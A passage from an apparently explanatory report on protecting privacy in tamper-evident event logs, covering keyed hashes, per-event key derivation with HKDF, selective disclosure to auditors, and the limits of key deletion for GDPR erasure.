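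Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping most of the content out of the log. The records would contain identifiers protected by keyed hashes, so nobody could check a guess against them without the secret key. The full text would go into an encrypted or access-controlled store. A hash of the hostile page takes up little space, but an investigator can't use it to recover the page's text if the site has since changed. The hire firm could reasonably keep full copies of public web pages and apply stricter controls to customers' e-mails.

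Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each event separately. A master secret produces a key K_t for each batch, and that produces a key for each event:

k_{t,i} = HKDF(K_t, event_id_i),

where HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot work out the rest. This protects the other events only if the operator controls what it discloses. A court that obtained K_t could read the whole batch.

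Destroying keys can also make old content unreadable without breaking the hash chain. But deleting one event's key is not enough, because anyone with K_t can recalculate it, and anyone with the master secret can calculate K_t. To erase one customer's e-mail, the firm would have to re-encrypt the events it wanted to keep from that batch and then make the old batch key unrecoverable. The event's time and the tool's name would remain readable and might still identify the customer. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this satisfies the GDPR.
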